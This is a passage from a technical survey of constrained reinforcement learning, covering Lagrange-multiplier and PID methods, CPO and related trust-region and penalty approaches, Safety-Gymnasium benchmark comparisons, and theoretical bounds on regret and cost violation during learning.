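$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-2a\,y,\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=2\eta\,x,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d^2x}{dt^2}=-4a\eta\,x ,$$

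where $a$ is the policy's learning rate. This is the equation of a weight on a spring without friction. When the cost has come back down to the limit, the multiplier is at its peak, so it pushes the cost well below the limit before it recovers. Stooke and colleagues found the same quarter-cycle offset between cost and multiplier in the training of a simulated robot.

Engineers know this behaviour from controllers that respond only to the accumulated error, which they call *integral control*. The usual remedy is PID control, which adds a term proportional to the current error and another for its rate of change. Stooke and colleagues apply it to the multiplier:

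$$\lambda_k=\max\big(0,\ K_P\,\Delta_k+K_I\,I_k+K_D\,\partial_k\big).$$

Here $\Delta_k=\hat C_k-B$ is the current excess, $I_k$ is the running sum of past excesses (never below zero), and $\partial_k$ is any increase in cost since the last round. The constants $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ set the strength of each term. If $K_P$ and $K_D$ are zero, this is essentially the ordinary update.

The proportional term acts as friction. In the example, it adds $K_P(2p-1)$ to the price, and the equation becomes

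$$\frac{d^2x}{dt^2}=-4a\eta\,x-4aK_P\,\frac{dx}{dt},$$

whose oscillations die away. The last term in the PID rule can raise the price while cost is still below the limit but rising, so it can prevent an overshoot that the other terms would only correct.

Stooke and colleagues tested the rule in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move towards goals among hazards. On a task with a four-legged robot and a cost limit of 200, the plain multiplier oscillated throughout training, while PID control damped the oscillations. Raising $K_I$ alone also removed the oscillations, but when $K_I$ was set high enough, the multiplier swung between extremes and the robot earned less reward. Adding the proportional term gave combinations of high reward and low total violation that the plain multiplier did not reach at any $K_I$ they tried.

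The right settings still depend on the units of reward. If success in the two-attempt example earned 10 instead of 1, the two attempts would score equally at a penalty of 2 per unit of cost. If the penalty started at 0.05 and rose by 0.1 each round, the learner would overspend for 20 rounds instead of two before its first basic attempt. Stooke and colleagues therefore rescale the cost part of each policy update to the same size as the reward part. With this change, training went almost identically whether they multiplied all rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

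### Settling on a policy to use

Damping can only make the policy settle if it is able to randomise. Adding a bonus for randomness to the score, a form of *regularisation*, makes it do so. If the bonus is $\tau$ times the entropy of the action odds, the best policy at price $\lambda$ makes the thorough attempt with probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(0.4-2\lambda)/\tau}} .$$

This changes smoothly with the multiplier instead of jumping at 0.2. With $\tau=0.1$ and the same start and step size as before, the multiplier goes from 0.05 to 0.141, 0.194 and 0.200, and the policy settles on the coin toss. The bonus does no harm here because the budget alone determines $p$. In a larger problem, it would also make the agent randomise in states where one action is clearly better.

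Another remedy is to save the policy from every round and choose one at random at the start of each run, so that the expected cost and reward equal the averages over the saved policies. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note that this is impractical with neural networks because it requires storing the whole sequence. A single network with the averaged parameters generally does not behave like a random choice among the saved networks.

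Their own method, introduced earlier, keeps adjusting the multiplier while the agent is in use. During training, one network learns the best policy for each randomly drawn multiplier, with the multiplier as part of the state, so it can later switch policies without relearning. The guarantee requires a policy that meets every limit with room to spare, bounded rewards and costs, and unbiased estimates of the long-run averages. The reward then falls short of the best by at most $\eta D^2/2$, where $D$ is the largest amount by which a single step can differ from its limit. In the two-attempt example, $D=1$ and $\eta=0.1$, so the shortfall is at most 0.05.

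The test used a robot that had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, respectively. All 100 test runs met the requirements, but each lasted 200,000 steps. The guarantee covers long-run averages, so it would not prevent a single short task from going over its budget.

### What a zero duality gap guarantees

Primal-dual training relies on strong duality, which for small problems follows from the linear programme. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) extends the result to continuous states and actions, assuming that rewards and costs are bounded and that at least one policy keeps its costs strictly below every limit. Although the reward is not a concave function of the policy, the proof shows that the best achievable reward is a concave function of the limits. If one policy is best for a strict limit and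 another for a loose one, some policy has the average of their occupancy measures, and therefore meets the average of the two limits and earns the average of their rewards.

This covers every possible policy, but a network can represent only some of them. Suppose that for any policy there is a setting of the network whose action odds in each state differ from it by at most $\epsilon$ in total. For a single limit, Paternain and colleagues prove that

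$$P^*\ \ge\ D_\theta\ \ge\ P^*-\frac{(R+\lambda_\epsilon C)\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where $P^*$ is the best achievable discounted reward, $D_\theta$ is the value of the network's dual problem, and $R$ and $C$ are the largest reward and cost of a step. The multiplier $\lambda_\epsilon$ is the optimal one for a slightly stricter limit. With $R=C=1$, $\gamma=0.99$, $\lambda_\epsilon=0.2$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the loss is at most 1.2, compared with a maximum possible reward of 100. If the limit is barely achievable, $\lambda_\epsilon$ can be very large and the bound becomes useless.

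In a small grid world, an agent could reach its goal over a short, unsafe bridge or a longer, safe one, and had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The duality gap practically disappeared when the learner solved the penalized problem exactly in each round. When the learner took only one gradient step per round, the gap shrank more slowly. Coarser policies, which had to treat neighbouring positions alike, had larger gaps, and the coarsest never learned to reach the goal.

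The bound applies to the value of the dual problem, which may differ from the reward of any policy the network can represent. If the agent in the two-attempt example could not randomise, the dual value would still be 0.6, but its best policy within the budget would succeed with probability 0.4. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that common networks have a similar limit, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. A single bell curve, for example, cannot represent an even chance of steering left or right around an obstacle.

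The duality gap can also reappear if the designer does not know the probability of each outcome and wants a policy that works under the worst plausible probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the gap is positive but shrinks to zero when the uncertainty is removed.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

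A primal-dual learner may break the limit many times during training, even if it eventually meets it. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method, CPO, that tries to keep every intermediate policy within the limit. CPO builds on *trust-region* methods, which allow the policy to change only a little in each update. Small changes matter because the learner has data only from the old policy, so its predictions for a very different one would be poor.

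The *advantage* $A_r(s,a)$ is the extra future reward from taking action $a$ once in state $s$, compared with following the old policy, and $A_c(s,a)$ is the same for cost. CPO chooses the new policy $\pi$ by solving

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{\pi}\quad & \mathbb{E}\big[A_r(s,a)\big]\\
\text{subject to}\quad & V_c^{\pi_k}+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_c(s,a)\big]\le B,\\
& \mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_k)\le\delta .
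\end{aligned}$$

The states in these averages come from the old policy $\pi_k$ and the actions from the new one. The middle line estimates the new policy's discounted cost by assuming that the new policy visits the same states as the old one. The last line is the trust region, where KL measures how much the action probabilities have changed on average.

Solving this exactly for a large network is impractical, so CPO uses a straight-line approximation for the reward and the cost. If $\Delta$ is the change in the network's parameters, $b$ the slope of the cost and $H$ a matrix that measures how strongly parameter changes affect the policy, the limits become

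$$V_c^{\pi_k}-B+b^{\top}\Delta\le 0,\qquad \tfrac12\Delta^{\top}H\Delta\le\delta .$$

CPO calculates a new multiplier from this small problem in every update, whereas primal-dual training carries its multiplier over from the last round. It then shortens the step if the sampled data show that it would break the predicted limit. When no step inside the trust region satisfies the limit, CPO ignores reward and takes a *recovery step* that only lowers cost:

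$$\Delta=-\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^{\top}H^{-1}b}}\;H^{-1}b .$$

Suppose $p$ in the two-attempt example can change by at most 0.05 per update. From $p=0.3$, CPO would raise it to 0.5 in four updates and stop there, because the next increase would break the limit. From $p=0.9$, where the average cost is 2.8, it would need eight updates to reach 0.5. The cost here is linear in $p$, so CPO's predictions are exact. In a task with many steps, changing the policy also changes which states the agent visits, so the true cost can exceed the predicted cost.

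Achiam and colleagues bound this error. After an exact solution of the update, the new policy's discounted cost is at most

$$B+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_C$ is the largest size, over all states, of the new policy's expected cost advantage. The bound assumes that the update has a solution and that the learner knows the old policy's cost and advantages exactly. It can also be very loose. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, the second term is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon_C$. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted cost can never exceed 100 anyway, so for a limit of 25 the bound is informative only if $\epsilon_C$ is below about 0.05.

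The experiments are stronger evidence than the bound. On simulated tasks such as running in a circle without leaving a safe strip, Achiam and colleagues found that CPO brought its cost almost directly to the limit. Primal-dual training with the same trust region often overshot or overcorrected. For example, a four-legged robot stayed roughly within the limit until it learned to run, around the 350th update. Its cost then spiked because the multiplier adjusted too slowly. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 on simpler tasks kept the cost within the limit but could greatly reduce the reward. Fixed penalties were even harder to set. For the four-legged robot, a penalty of 1 per unit led to enormous costs, while a penalty of 5 made it avoid cost but earn no reward. To leave room for error, CPO used a stricter cost on most tasks, which also counted states from which the robot was likely to enter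 danger soon.

Later results have been less favourable to CPO. Stooke and colleagues cite a Safety Gym comparison in which simple multiplier methods matched or beat it. According to *Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025), CPO tends to oscillate around the limit in practice, because its cost estimates are noisy and the limit affects an update only when the policy is already close to it. The paper's alternative, C-TRPO, changes the trust region's distance measure so that a policy's distance grows without bound as its cost approaches the limit. If the calculations are exact and the starting policy is safe, every policy in the region is safe. Sampling errors can still take the policy over the limit. C-TRPO, like CPO, then updates the policy only to reduce cost until the policy is safe again.

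### Penalties and projections

Penalty methods replace the limit with a penalty term in the objective. The introduction used a fixed penalty per unit of cost, but here the penalty depends on how the cost compares with the budget. The shape of the penalty determines which policy training converges to. Let $C$ be the average cost in the two-attempt example.

- A *logarithmic barrier* adds $m\log(2-C)$ to the score, which falls without bound as the cost approaches the budget. The policy settles at $C=2-5m$. With $m=0.02$ it spends 1.9 and succeeds 58% of the time, so it never quite uses the budget. IPO, or interior-point policy optimisation, works this way and needs a starting policy that already meets the limit.
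- A *linear excess penalty* charges $\kappa$ for each unit above the budget and nothing below it. If $\kappa$ is greater than 0.2, the price at which the attempts tie, the best policy spends exactly 2. If it is smaller, the agent always makes the thorough attempt. The method P3O uses this kind of charge.
- A *quadratic excess penalty* charges $\tfrac{\kappa}{2}(C-2)^2$ above the budget. The policy settles at $C=2+0.2/\kappa$, which is over the limit for every finite $\kappa$. Adding a learned multiplier, as the method APPO does, can remove this excess, and the quadratic term then damps the multiplier's oscillations much as PID control does.

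A very large $\kappa$ in the linear penalty magnifies errors in the estimated cost, as Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) point out in *CSPO*. Their primal-dual method adds an extra penalty for excess cost, whose strength depends on how sensitive the cost is to the network's parameters. The correction is weaker where a small parameter change would change the cost a lot, to avoid overshooting, and stronger where the cost barely responds. The extra penalty disappears once the policy is within the limit, so the method keeps the same solutions as the original problem.

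Projection methods improve reward and enforce the cost limit in separate steps. PCPO, a variant of CPO, first takes the step that most improves reward while ignoring cost, then moves to the nearest policy that meets the limit. CPO instead looks for the most rewarding step among those it predicts will meet the limit, which may not lead to the nearest acceptable policy. Milosevic and colleagues say that projection makes training more stable but limits reward. In Belouadah and colleagues' tests on a four-legged robot, PCPO earned a reward of 1,729 at a cost of 18.5, while CPO earned 3,056 at a cost of 19.6.

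### Results on Safety-Gymnasium

Most recent comparisons use Safety-Gymnasium, a suite of simulated robots. In its locomotion tasks, a robot earns reward for moving forward and incurs cost for going too fast. In its navigation tasks, it earns reward for reaching goals and incurs cost in unsafe regions. The usual limit is an average cost of 25 per run. Belouadah and colleagues compared 12 methods on nine tasks, training each with five random seeds. The results below give reward, then cost, for two locomotion tasks (Ant and Hopper) and two navigation tasks.

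| Method | Ant | Hopper | PointGoal | PointButton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSPO | 3,232 / 24.5 | 1,692 / 7.1 | 23.8 / 23.7 | 10.2 / 24.4 |
| Plain multiplier | 3,134 / 24.3 | 607 / 22.6 | 21.8 / 22.0 | 9.1 / 24.1 |
| PID multiplier | 3,190 / 25.3 | 1,579 / 21.4 | 6.4 / 25.1 | 1.4 / 24.0 |
| CPO | 3,056 / 19.6 | 1,639 / 28.1 | 22.6 / 26.9 | 7.0 / 25.0 |
| C-TRPO | 3,043 / 18.0 | 1,597 / 23.2 | 19.3 / 24.8 | 6.5 / 28.9 |
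| Logarithmic barrier (IPO) | 3,124 / 26.6 | 186 / 27.1 | 23.4 / 27.5 | 7.9 / 28.6 |

CSPO has the highest reward in all four columns and meets the limit each time, but several of its leads are small. On PointGoal, APPO earned 23.1 at a cost of 24.3, and its confidence interval overlaps with CSPO's. On another locomotion task, HalfCheetah, CSPO earned 2,008, while the first-order projection method FOCOPS earned 2,871 and the PID multiplier 2,798, both within the limit. Belouadah and colleagues also set the strength of CSPO's correction separately for locomotion (0.85) and navigation (0.3).

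A strict cutoff at the cost limit exaggerates some differences between methods. On Ant, the PID multiplier earned almost as much reward as CSPO but counts as a failure because its average cost was 25.3, just above the limit of 25. A designer who needs to stay below 25 could train with a limit of 24, so this failure is weak evidence about which method is better.

The PID results on the navigation tasks are more puzzling, since Stooke and colleagues found that PID control helped on similar tasks. *SGPC*, a 2026 paper that proposes another method, reports very different numbers. It studies *off-policy* learners, which reuse stored data from earlier policies, whereas the methods in the table learn only from fresh runs. On PointGoal1 with a cost limit of 25, the off-policy algorithm SAC earned a reward of 26.2 with a PID multiplier and 20.6 with a plain one. However, its average cost with PID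 was 26.5, slightly over the limit. The implementation and tuning of a PID multiplier may therefore matter more than the choice to use one.

The amount of training also affects the ranking. CPO earned 22.6 on PointGoal in Belouadah and colleagues' tests but only 7.1 on PointGoal1 in *SGPC*, which gave every method three million steps on that task. CPO was still improving on several tasks when training ended. A comparison with a fixed number of steps is fair if experience is hard to collect, as with a physical robot, but it doesn't show which method would eventually find the best policy.

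*SGPC* changes only how the policy learns. When the cost critic predicts that an action is unsafe, the learner tries small random changes to it and trains the policy towards a nearby action with a lower predicted violation. A second multiplier sets the strength of this guidance. It does not fall when the policy becomes safe, so the guidance returns at full strength if the policy leaves the safe region. The paper tested the method under three limits, again with five seeds. The table gives reward and cost. TD3 is another standard off-policy algorithm.

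| Method | Ant, limit 25 | Ant, limit 15 | Ant, limit 5 | PointGoal1, limit 25 | PointGoal1, limit 15 | PointGoal1, limit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, plain multiplier | 1,331 / 22.1 | 964 / 1.0 | 1,953 / 0.5 | 20.6 / 21.3 | 17.5 / 11.7 | 17.6 / 5.1 |
| SAC, PID multiplier | 1,618 / 27.9 | 2,829 / 5.4 | 1,263 / 6.8 | 26.2 / 26.5 | 15.0 / 8.7 | 11.4 / 2.9 |
| TD3, PID multiplier | 1,506 / 13.8 | 1,967 / 28.2 | 2,527 / 7.4 | 23.9 / 23.1 | 24.4 / 11.5 | 22.8 / 3.4 |
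| CVPO | 1,659 / 10.7 | 1,721 / 24.6 | 1,972 / 4.2 | 26.8 / 24.9 | 26.4 / 17.8 | 25.8 / 7.3 |
| SAC, safer-action guidance | 2,886 / 7.0 | 2,760 / 0.1 | 2,829 / 0.6 | 25.6 / 12.6 | 19.4 / 4.1 | 18.7 / 1.8 |

Among the seven methods in the full comparison, SAC with a PID multiplier ranked fifth by reward on Ant at a cost limit of 25, first at 15 and last at 5. A stricter limit cannot raise the best achievable reward, so the increase from 1,618 at a limit of 25 to 2,829 at 15 must come from training. The standard deviation of its reward was around 1,500 at limits of 25 and 5, which suggests that some seeds learned to run and others did not. Five seeds are too few to rank methods that vary this much.

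The guided version of SAC did well on Ant at every limit, and its results varied much less. On PointGoal1, CVPO, which uses a trust region, earned the most reward at every limit but exceeded the two stricter ones. TD3 with a PID multiplier earned the most among the methods that met those two limits. The guided version used about half of its budget or less at every limit. *SGPC* treats lower cost as better, which makes sense if cost represents harm. If cost represents a resource the agent is free to use, the unused budget is only useful as a safety margin, and leaving it unused may have reduced the reward on PointGoal1.

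### Learning from recorded runs

All of these methods let the agent break the limit while it learns, which is unacceptable in some settings. *Offline* safe reinforcement learning uses only a fixed set of recorded runs, and some offline methods train a single policy for many cost limits. The *constrained decision transformer*, which *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* analyses and extends, learns to predict each recorded action from the recent history and the total reward and cost that followed in that run. In use, the designer enters a desired reward and a cost limit instead, and can change them without retraining. But the network learns to match both numbers, rather than to get as much reward as possible while staying under the cost limit. It also cannot reliably produce combinations of reward and cost that are rare in the data. The paper bounds the gap between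 the requested and actual totals by a quantity that grows with $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the minimum share of recorded runs from a given start that achieved the requested pair. If one run in 1,000 combined high reward with low cost, $1/\alpha$ is 1,000; if one in ten did, it is 10. The paper's method adds a cost penalty with a learned multiplier, gives more weight to recorded runs with a good balance of reward and cost, and uses estimates of future reward to favour better actions. The paper reports better trade-offs than earlier methods across several cost limits with a single trained policy.

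## How much does an agent overspend while it is still learning?

An agent that learns by trial and error must act before it knows what its actions cost, so it may exceed its budget many times before it learns not to. Theorists add up the overspending and the lost reward over the learning period and prove bounds on how fast each total can grow. Most of these results cover problems with few enough states to list, unlike the deep methods in the previous section, and most concern expected cost. The growth rates below leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

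### How a total can hide violations

Suppose the agent learns over $K$ runs, which this literature calls *episodes*, and uses policy $\pi_k$ in episode $k$. If $V_r^*$ is the best expected reward within the limit, then

$$\text{Regret}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V_r^*-V_r^{\pi_k}\big),\qquad \text{Violation}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V_c^{\pi_k}-B\big).$$

For a good learner, both sums grow more slowly than $K$, so their averages per episode approach zero. If a sum grows as $\sqrt K$, for example, 100 times as many episodes make the total ten times larger and the average ten times smaller.

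Both sums are signed, so positive and negative terms cancel, which can be misleading. In the example with a budget of 2, an agent that alternates between the basic attempt (cost 1) and the thorough one (cost 3) exceeds the limit in half of its episodes, but its violation after any even number of episodes is zero. Its regret is also zero, because the thorough attempt's success rate of 0.8 is as far above the best permitted rate of 0.6 as the basic attempt's 0.4 is below it.

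Efroni and colleagues call this "error cancellations" and also study a stronger measure that counts only the positive terms:

$$\text{Violation}_+(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big(0,\ V_c^{\pi_k}-B\big).$$

For the alternating agent this is $K/2$. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that a bound on the positive sum also limits how many episodes can exceed the limit by a given amount. If the sum is at most $\sqrt K$, then at most $\sqrt K/\epsilon$ episodes can exceed the limit by $\epsilon$ or more. Over a million episodes with $\epsilon=0.1$, that is 10,000 episodes, or 1%.

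The signed sum suits pooled spending, such as a shared monthly bill, but not injuries. Even the positive sum counts only each policy's expected cost, so the policy that chooses between the two attempts by coin toss has no violation.

Overspending can also hide poor performance by making regret negative in some episodes. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) bounds this effect for one-step problems. A policy can outperform the best permitted one only by exceeding the budget, and its advantage is at most the optimal multiplier times the excess. In the example, the multiplier is 0.2, and a thorough attempt gains exactly 0.2 by spending one unit over budget.

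### Assuming the best about cost

Many algorithms use *optimism* to give a learning agent a reason to try actions it knows little about. The agent picks the most favourable model consistent with the data so far and follows the best policy for that model. The policy is good if the model is right, and otherwise the agent collects data that correct the model.

Efroni and colleagues apply this idea to constrained problems in an algorithm called OptCMDP. Before each episode, it computes a range of plausible values for every reward, cost and transition probability. Each range narrows roughly as $1/\sqrt n$ after $n$ observations. The algorithm then solves a linear programme that uses the highest plausible rewards and lowest plausible costs, and chooses the policy and transition probabilities together. As long as the true values lie within the ranges, the best permitted policy satisfies this programme's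 limit.

An agent that assumes low costs overspends. Suppose that in the two-attempt example the cost of a thorough attempt varies from run to run, with an average of 3, and that this average is the only thing the agent doesn't know. After $n$ thorough attempts it knows the average to within $1/\sqrt n$. Assume for simplicity that its estimate is exactly 3. After four attempts the plausible range is 2.5 to 3.5. An optimistic agent plans with 2.5 and makes the thorough attempt with probability 2/3, expecting to spend $1+1.5\times 2/3=2$ on average. It actually spends 2.33 on average. After 100 attempts it plans with 2.9 and actually spends 2.05 on average.

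The agent overspends by about $1/(2\sqrt n)$ per episode, so its total overspend grows as $\sqrt K$. After 10,000 episodes it has overspent by roughly 140 units, compared with a total allowance of 20,000.

For $S$ states and $A$ actions, OptCMDP's regret and violation both grow at most as $S\sqrt{AH^4K}$, even when good episodes are not allowed to offset bad ones. Its linear programme has about $S^2AH$ unknowns. A second version, OptCMDP-bonus, reduces this to about $SAH$ by replacing the range of transition probabilities with a bonus for rarely tried actions. However, the part of its bound that does not depend on $K$ is much larger.

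Efroni and colleagues also analysed two algorithms that need less computation and learn a multiplier, as most deep methods do. Their violation also grows as $\sqrt K$, but only as a signed sum, so when the policy oscillates, underspending in some episodes offsets overspending in others. They thought this weakness came from the optimisation method rather than from their proof, and left open whether a multiplier method could do better.

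Müller and colleagues partly answered this question with an algorithm that adds a quadratic penalty for excess cost to the multiplier. The penalty stops the oscillation, and the positive sums of both regret and violation grow as $\sqrt K$. However, the agent must already know a policy that stays strictly below the limit, and by how much. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) instead prevents cancellation with a multiplier that accumulates only positive estimated violations, so an episode below the limit does not offset one above it.

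A learner can also reduce violations by planning with a stricter limit and gradually relaxing it. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) uses a safety margin that shrinks as $k^{-1/6}$. The positive violation then stays almost constant as learning continues, but regret may grow as $K^{5/6}$. Over a million episodes, $K^{5/6}$ is 100,000, while $\sqrt K$ is 1,000. The method is therefore worthwhile only if violations matter much more than reward.

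### Starting from a policy that is known to be safe

To avoid violations altogether, an agent must be *pessimistic* about cost and plan with the highest plausible value. After four thorough attempts, a pessimistic agent assumes that a thorough attempt costs 3.5 on average, so it makes one with probability 0.4. The agent's true average cost is then 1.8, within the budget of 2. As the range of plausible values narrows, the probability rises towards 0.5.

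The agent has no data in the first episode, so besides pessimism it needs a policy already known to be safe, and that policy should leave part of the budget unused. In the example, suppose the agent knows that the basic attempt costs 1, but knows only an upper bound of 10 on the cost of a thorough one. It can then make the thorough attempt with probability 1/9 and the basic attempt otherwise, because the expected cost is at most $8/9+10/9=2$. These occasional thorough attempts let it learn their true cost without breaking the limit.

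Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, turn this into an algorithm for problems with many steps. The agent starts with a safe baseline policy and knows its margin $\xi$, the amount by which the baseline's expected cost stays below the budget. The algorithm plans with the cost

$$\bar c_k(s,a)=\hat c_k(s,a)+\beta_k(s,a)+H\,\beta^P_k(s,a),$$

where $\hat c_k$ is the average cost observed so far, $\beta_k$ covers the uncertainty about that average, and $\beta^P_k$ covers the uncertainty about which state comes next. Both allowances shrink as the agent gains experience.

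High assumed costs discourage the agent from trying unfamiliar actions, so DOPE adds a reward bonus for those actions and chooses favourable transition probabilities from the plausible range. The last term in the formula prevents these probabilities from making a dangerous policy look safe, because it adds at least as much to the policy's estimated cost as they can take away.

At first, the allowances may be so large that no policy appears to meet the limit, so DOPE runs the baseline for a number of episodes that grows as $S^2AH^4/\xi^2$. With high probability, every policy it uses keeps expected cost within the limit, and its regret grows at most as $(SH^3/\xi)\sqrt{AK}$.

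Bura and colleagues tested DOPE on a simulated base station that streams media to a device. The station must keep the device's buffer from running empty while using its fast service for at most five steps out of ten on average. Over 20 runs, DOPE never exceeded this limit, while OptCMDP had less regret but exceeded it substantially. OptPess-LP, an earlier pessimistic method, also kept to the limit, but it was so conservative that its regret was still growing linearly at the end. DOPE had slightly less regret when it started from a baseline closer to the limit, even though the smaller margin makes its regret bound larger. The bound is therefore a poor guide to choosing a baseline.

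If the agent knows no safe policy, it has to find one first. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) confines all violations to an initial estimation phase, after which every policy is safe with high probability.

In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) extend safe learning to systems with continuous states and actions, including a real robot. Their algorithm draws possible models of the system and accepts a policy only if it meets the limit in all of them. The guarantee requires at least one of these models to be close to the real system. If a single draw has a 0.1% chance of being close, about 3,000 draws give a 95% chance that at least one is. They found far fewer draws were enough in practice, though the formal guarantee does not cover this. They also assume a prior model good enough to certify one policy as safe by some margin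 before learning starts.

### What happens when the margin shrinks

Many of these results assume the *Slater condition*, which holds if some policy has an expected cost strictly below the limit. Several algorithms only need such a policy to exist, while DOPE and the method of Müller and colleagues must be given one.

The condition matters to multiplier methods because it limits how large the multiplier can be. At the best price $\lambda^*$, no policy can score higher than $V_r^*$. A policy $\bar\pi$ with margin $\xi$ scores at least $V_r^{\bar\pi}+\lambda^*\xi$, so

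$$\lambda^*\le\frac{V_r^*-V_r^{\bar\pi}}{\xi}.$$

With a budget of 2, the basic attempt has a margin of 1, and the bound is $(0.6-0.4)/1=0.2$, which equals the true multiplier. If these rewards are not known in advance, and the only information is that each step's reward is between 0 and 1, the learner has to allow for a multiplier of up to $H/\xi$, as *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) does. Cutting the budget from 2 to 1.1 raises this limit from 1 to 10, although the true multiplier is still 0.2. A small margin can therefore make a guarantee much worse without making the best policy any more sensitive to the budget.

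A small margin makes safe exploration harder. The agent that could make the thorough attempt in one episode out of nine can make it in only one out of 90 if the budget is 1.1, and must never make it if the budget is 1. In DOPE's bounds, halving the margin doubles the regret and quadruples the number of episodes that run the baseline.

A learner that does not aim for zero violation may not need a margin. Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* that regret and violation can both grow as $\sqrt K$ even if every permitted policy uses the entire budget. They also bound the positive violation.

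| Method | Needs a known safe policy | Regret | Violation | Violations can cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues, linear programme | No | $\sqrt K$ | $\sqrt K$ | No |
| Efroni and colleagues, multiplier | No | $\sqrt K$ | $\sqrt K$ | Yes |
| Müller and colleagues | Yes | $\sqrt K$ | $\sqrt K$ | No |
| *Near-Constant Strong Violation* | No | $K^{5/6}$ | Almost constant | No |
| Bura and colleagues | Yes | $\sqrt K$ | Zero | No |

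### Tasks that never reset

Some tasks have no episodes. A wireless transmitter, for example, may have to keep its average delay below a limit for as long as it operates. In such tasks, regret and violation are sums over $T$ individual steps, and regret compares the agent's reward with the best long-run average. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) gives the first computationally efficient algorithm for a broad class of these problems in which regret and violation both grow as $\sqrt T$, the best possible rate when an algorithm must control both. The problems are *weakly communicating*, which means that, apart from some states the agent eventually leaves for good, it can get from any state to any other, so no mistake traps it permanently.

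A previous multiplier method, in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026), achieved only $T^{2/3}$. It divides the run into blocks of $H$ steps, plans for one block at a time and updates the multiplier after each. The violation in a block can be as large as $H$, so the multiplier can jump a long way. With $K=T/H$ blocks and a step size of $\eta$, the standard analysis gives an error of

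$$\frac{\lambda^2}{2\eta}+\frac{\eta K H^2}{2},$$

which is $\lambda\sqrt{HT}$ at the best step size. Shorter blocks reduce this error, but planning one block at a time adds a roughly constant error per block, or $T/H$ in total. The two errors balance when $H=T^{1/3}$, and both then grow as $T^{2/3}$. Over a million steps that is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for $\sqrt T$.

A changing multiplier causes a second difficulty. Each update changes the penalised reward, so the agent's estimates of future value shift even when it has learned nothing new about the environment. The best methods for unconstrained problems rely on keeping these shifts small.

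Yu and colleagues avoid both problems by recording the cumulative violation in the state, much as Sauté RL records the remaining budget. If $\alpha$ is the permitted average cost per step, the new variable starts at $z_1=0$ and follows

$$z_{t+1}=z_t+c(s_t,a_t)-\alpha ,$$

apart from rounding to a fine grid. The agent then maximises a reshaped reward,

$$\tilde r_t=r(s_t,a_t)+\Phi(z_t)-\Phi(z_{t+1}),$$

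where $\Phi$ is the *Huber potential*:

$$\Phi(z)=\begin{cases}0 & z\le 0,\\[2pt] \Lambda z^2/(2W) & 0<z\le W,\\[2pt] \Lambda\,(z-W/2) & z>W.\end{cases}$$

The slope of $\Phi$ is the penalty for one more unit of cost. It is zero while the agent is within its allowance, rises steadily as the cumulative violation grows to $W$, and then stays at $\Lambda$. Yu and colleagues set $W=\sqrt T$ and $\Lambda=2/\xi$. For a million steps and a margin of $\xi=0.5$, the penalty per unit is about 1 when the agent is 250 units over, 2 when it is 500 over and 4 from 1,000 onwards. This penalty changes with the state, as a multiplier would, but follows a fixed rule.

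Capping the slope keeps the reward at each step within fixed bounds, which the analysis requires. A purely quadratic potential, whose slope keeps increasing, would violate this requirement, as would the infinite penalty in Sauté's ideal version. The extra variable gives the agent nothing more to learn, because Yu and colleagues assume that the agent already knows the rewards and costs and has to estimate only the transition probabilities.

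When one adds up the reshaped rewards, each $\Phi(z_{t+1})$ cancels with the next step's $\Phi(z_t)$. This *telescoping sum* leaves

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\tilde r_t=\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(s_t,a_t)-\Phi(z_{T+1}).$$

Over the whole run, the agent thus pays a single charge that depends only on its final cumulative violation. The proof uses this in three steps:

1. The reshaped problem has no limit, so the agent can learn it with optimism, as in an ordinary MDP. Its regret there grows as $\sqrt T$.
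2. By the telescoping sum, the original regret plus $\Phi(z_{T+1})$ also grows at most as $\sqrt T$. Since $\Phi$ is never negative, this bounds the original regret.
3. Overspending could make the regret very negative and leave room for a large $\Phi$. But each unit of overspending gains at most $\lambda^*$ in reward, and the Slater condition ensures that $\lambda^*\le 1/\xi$. Once $z$ exceeds $W$, each further unit adds $2/\xi$ to the charge, at least twice what it can gain. The final violation therefore also grows at most as $\sqrt T$.

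A smaller $W$ makes the price change too quickly within a block, while a larger one lets the agent overspend too much before the full price applies.

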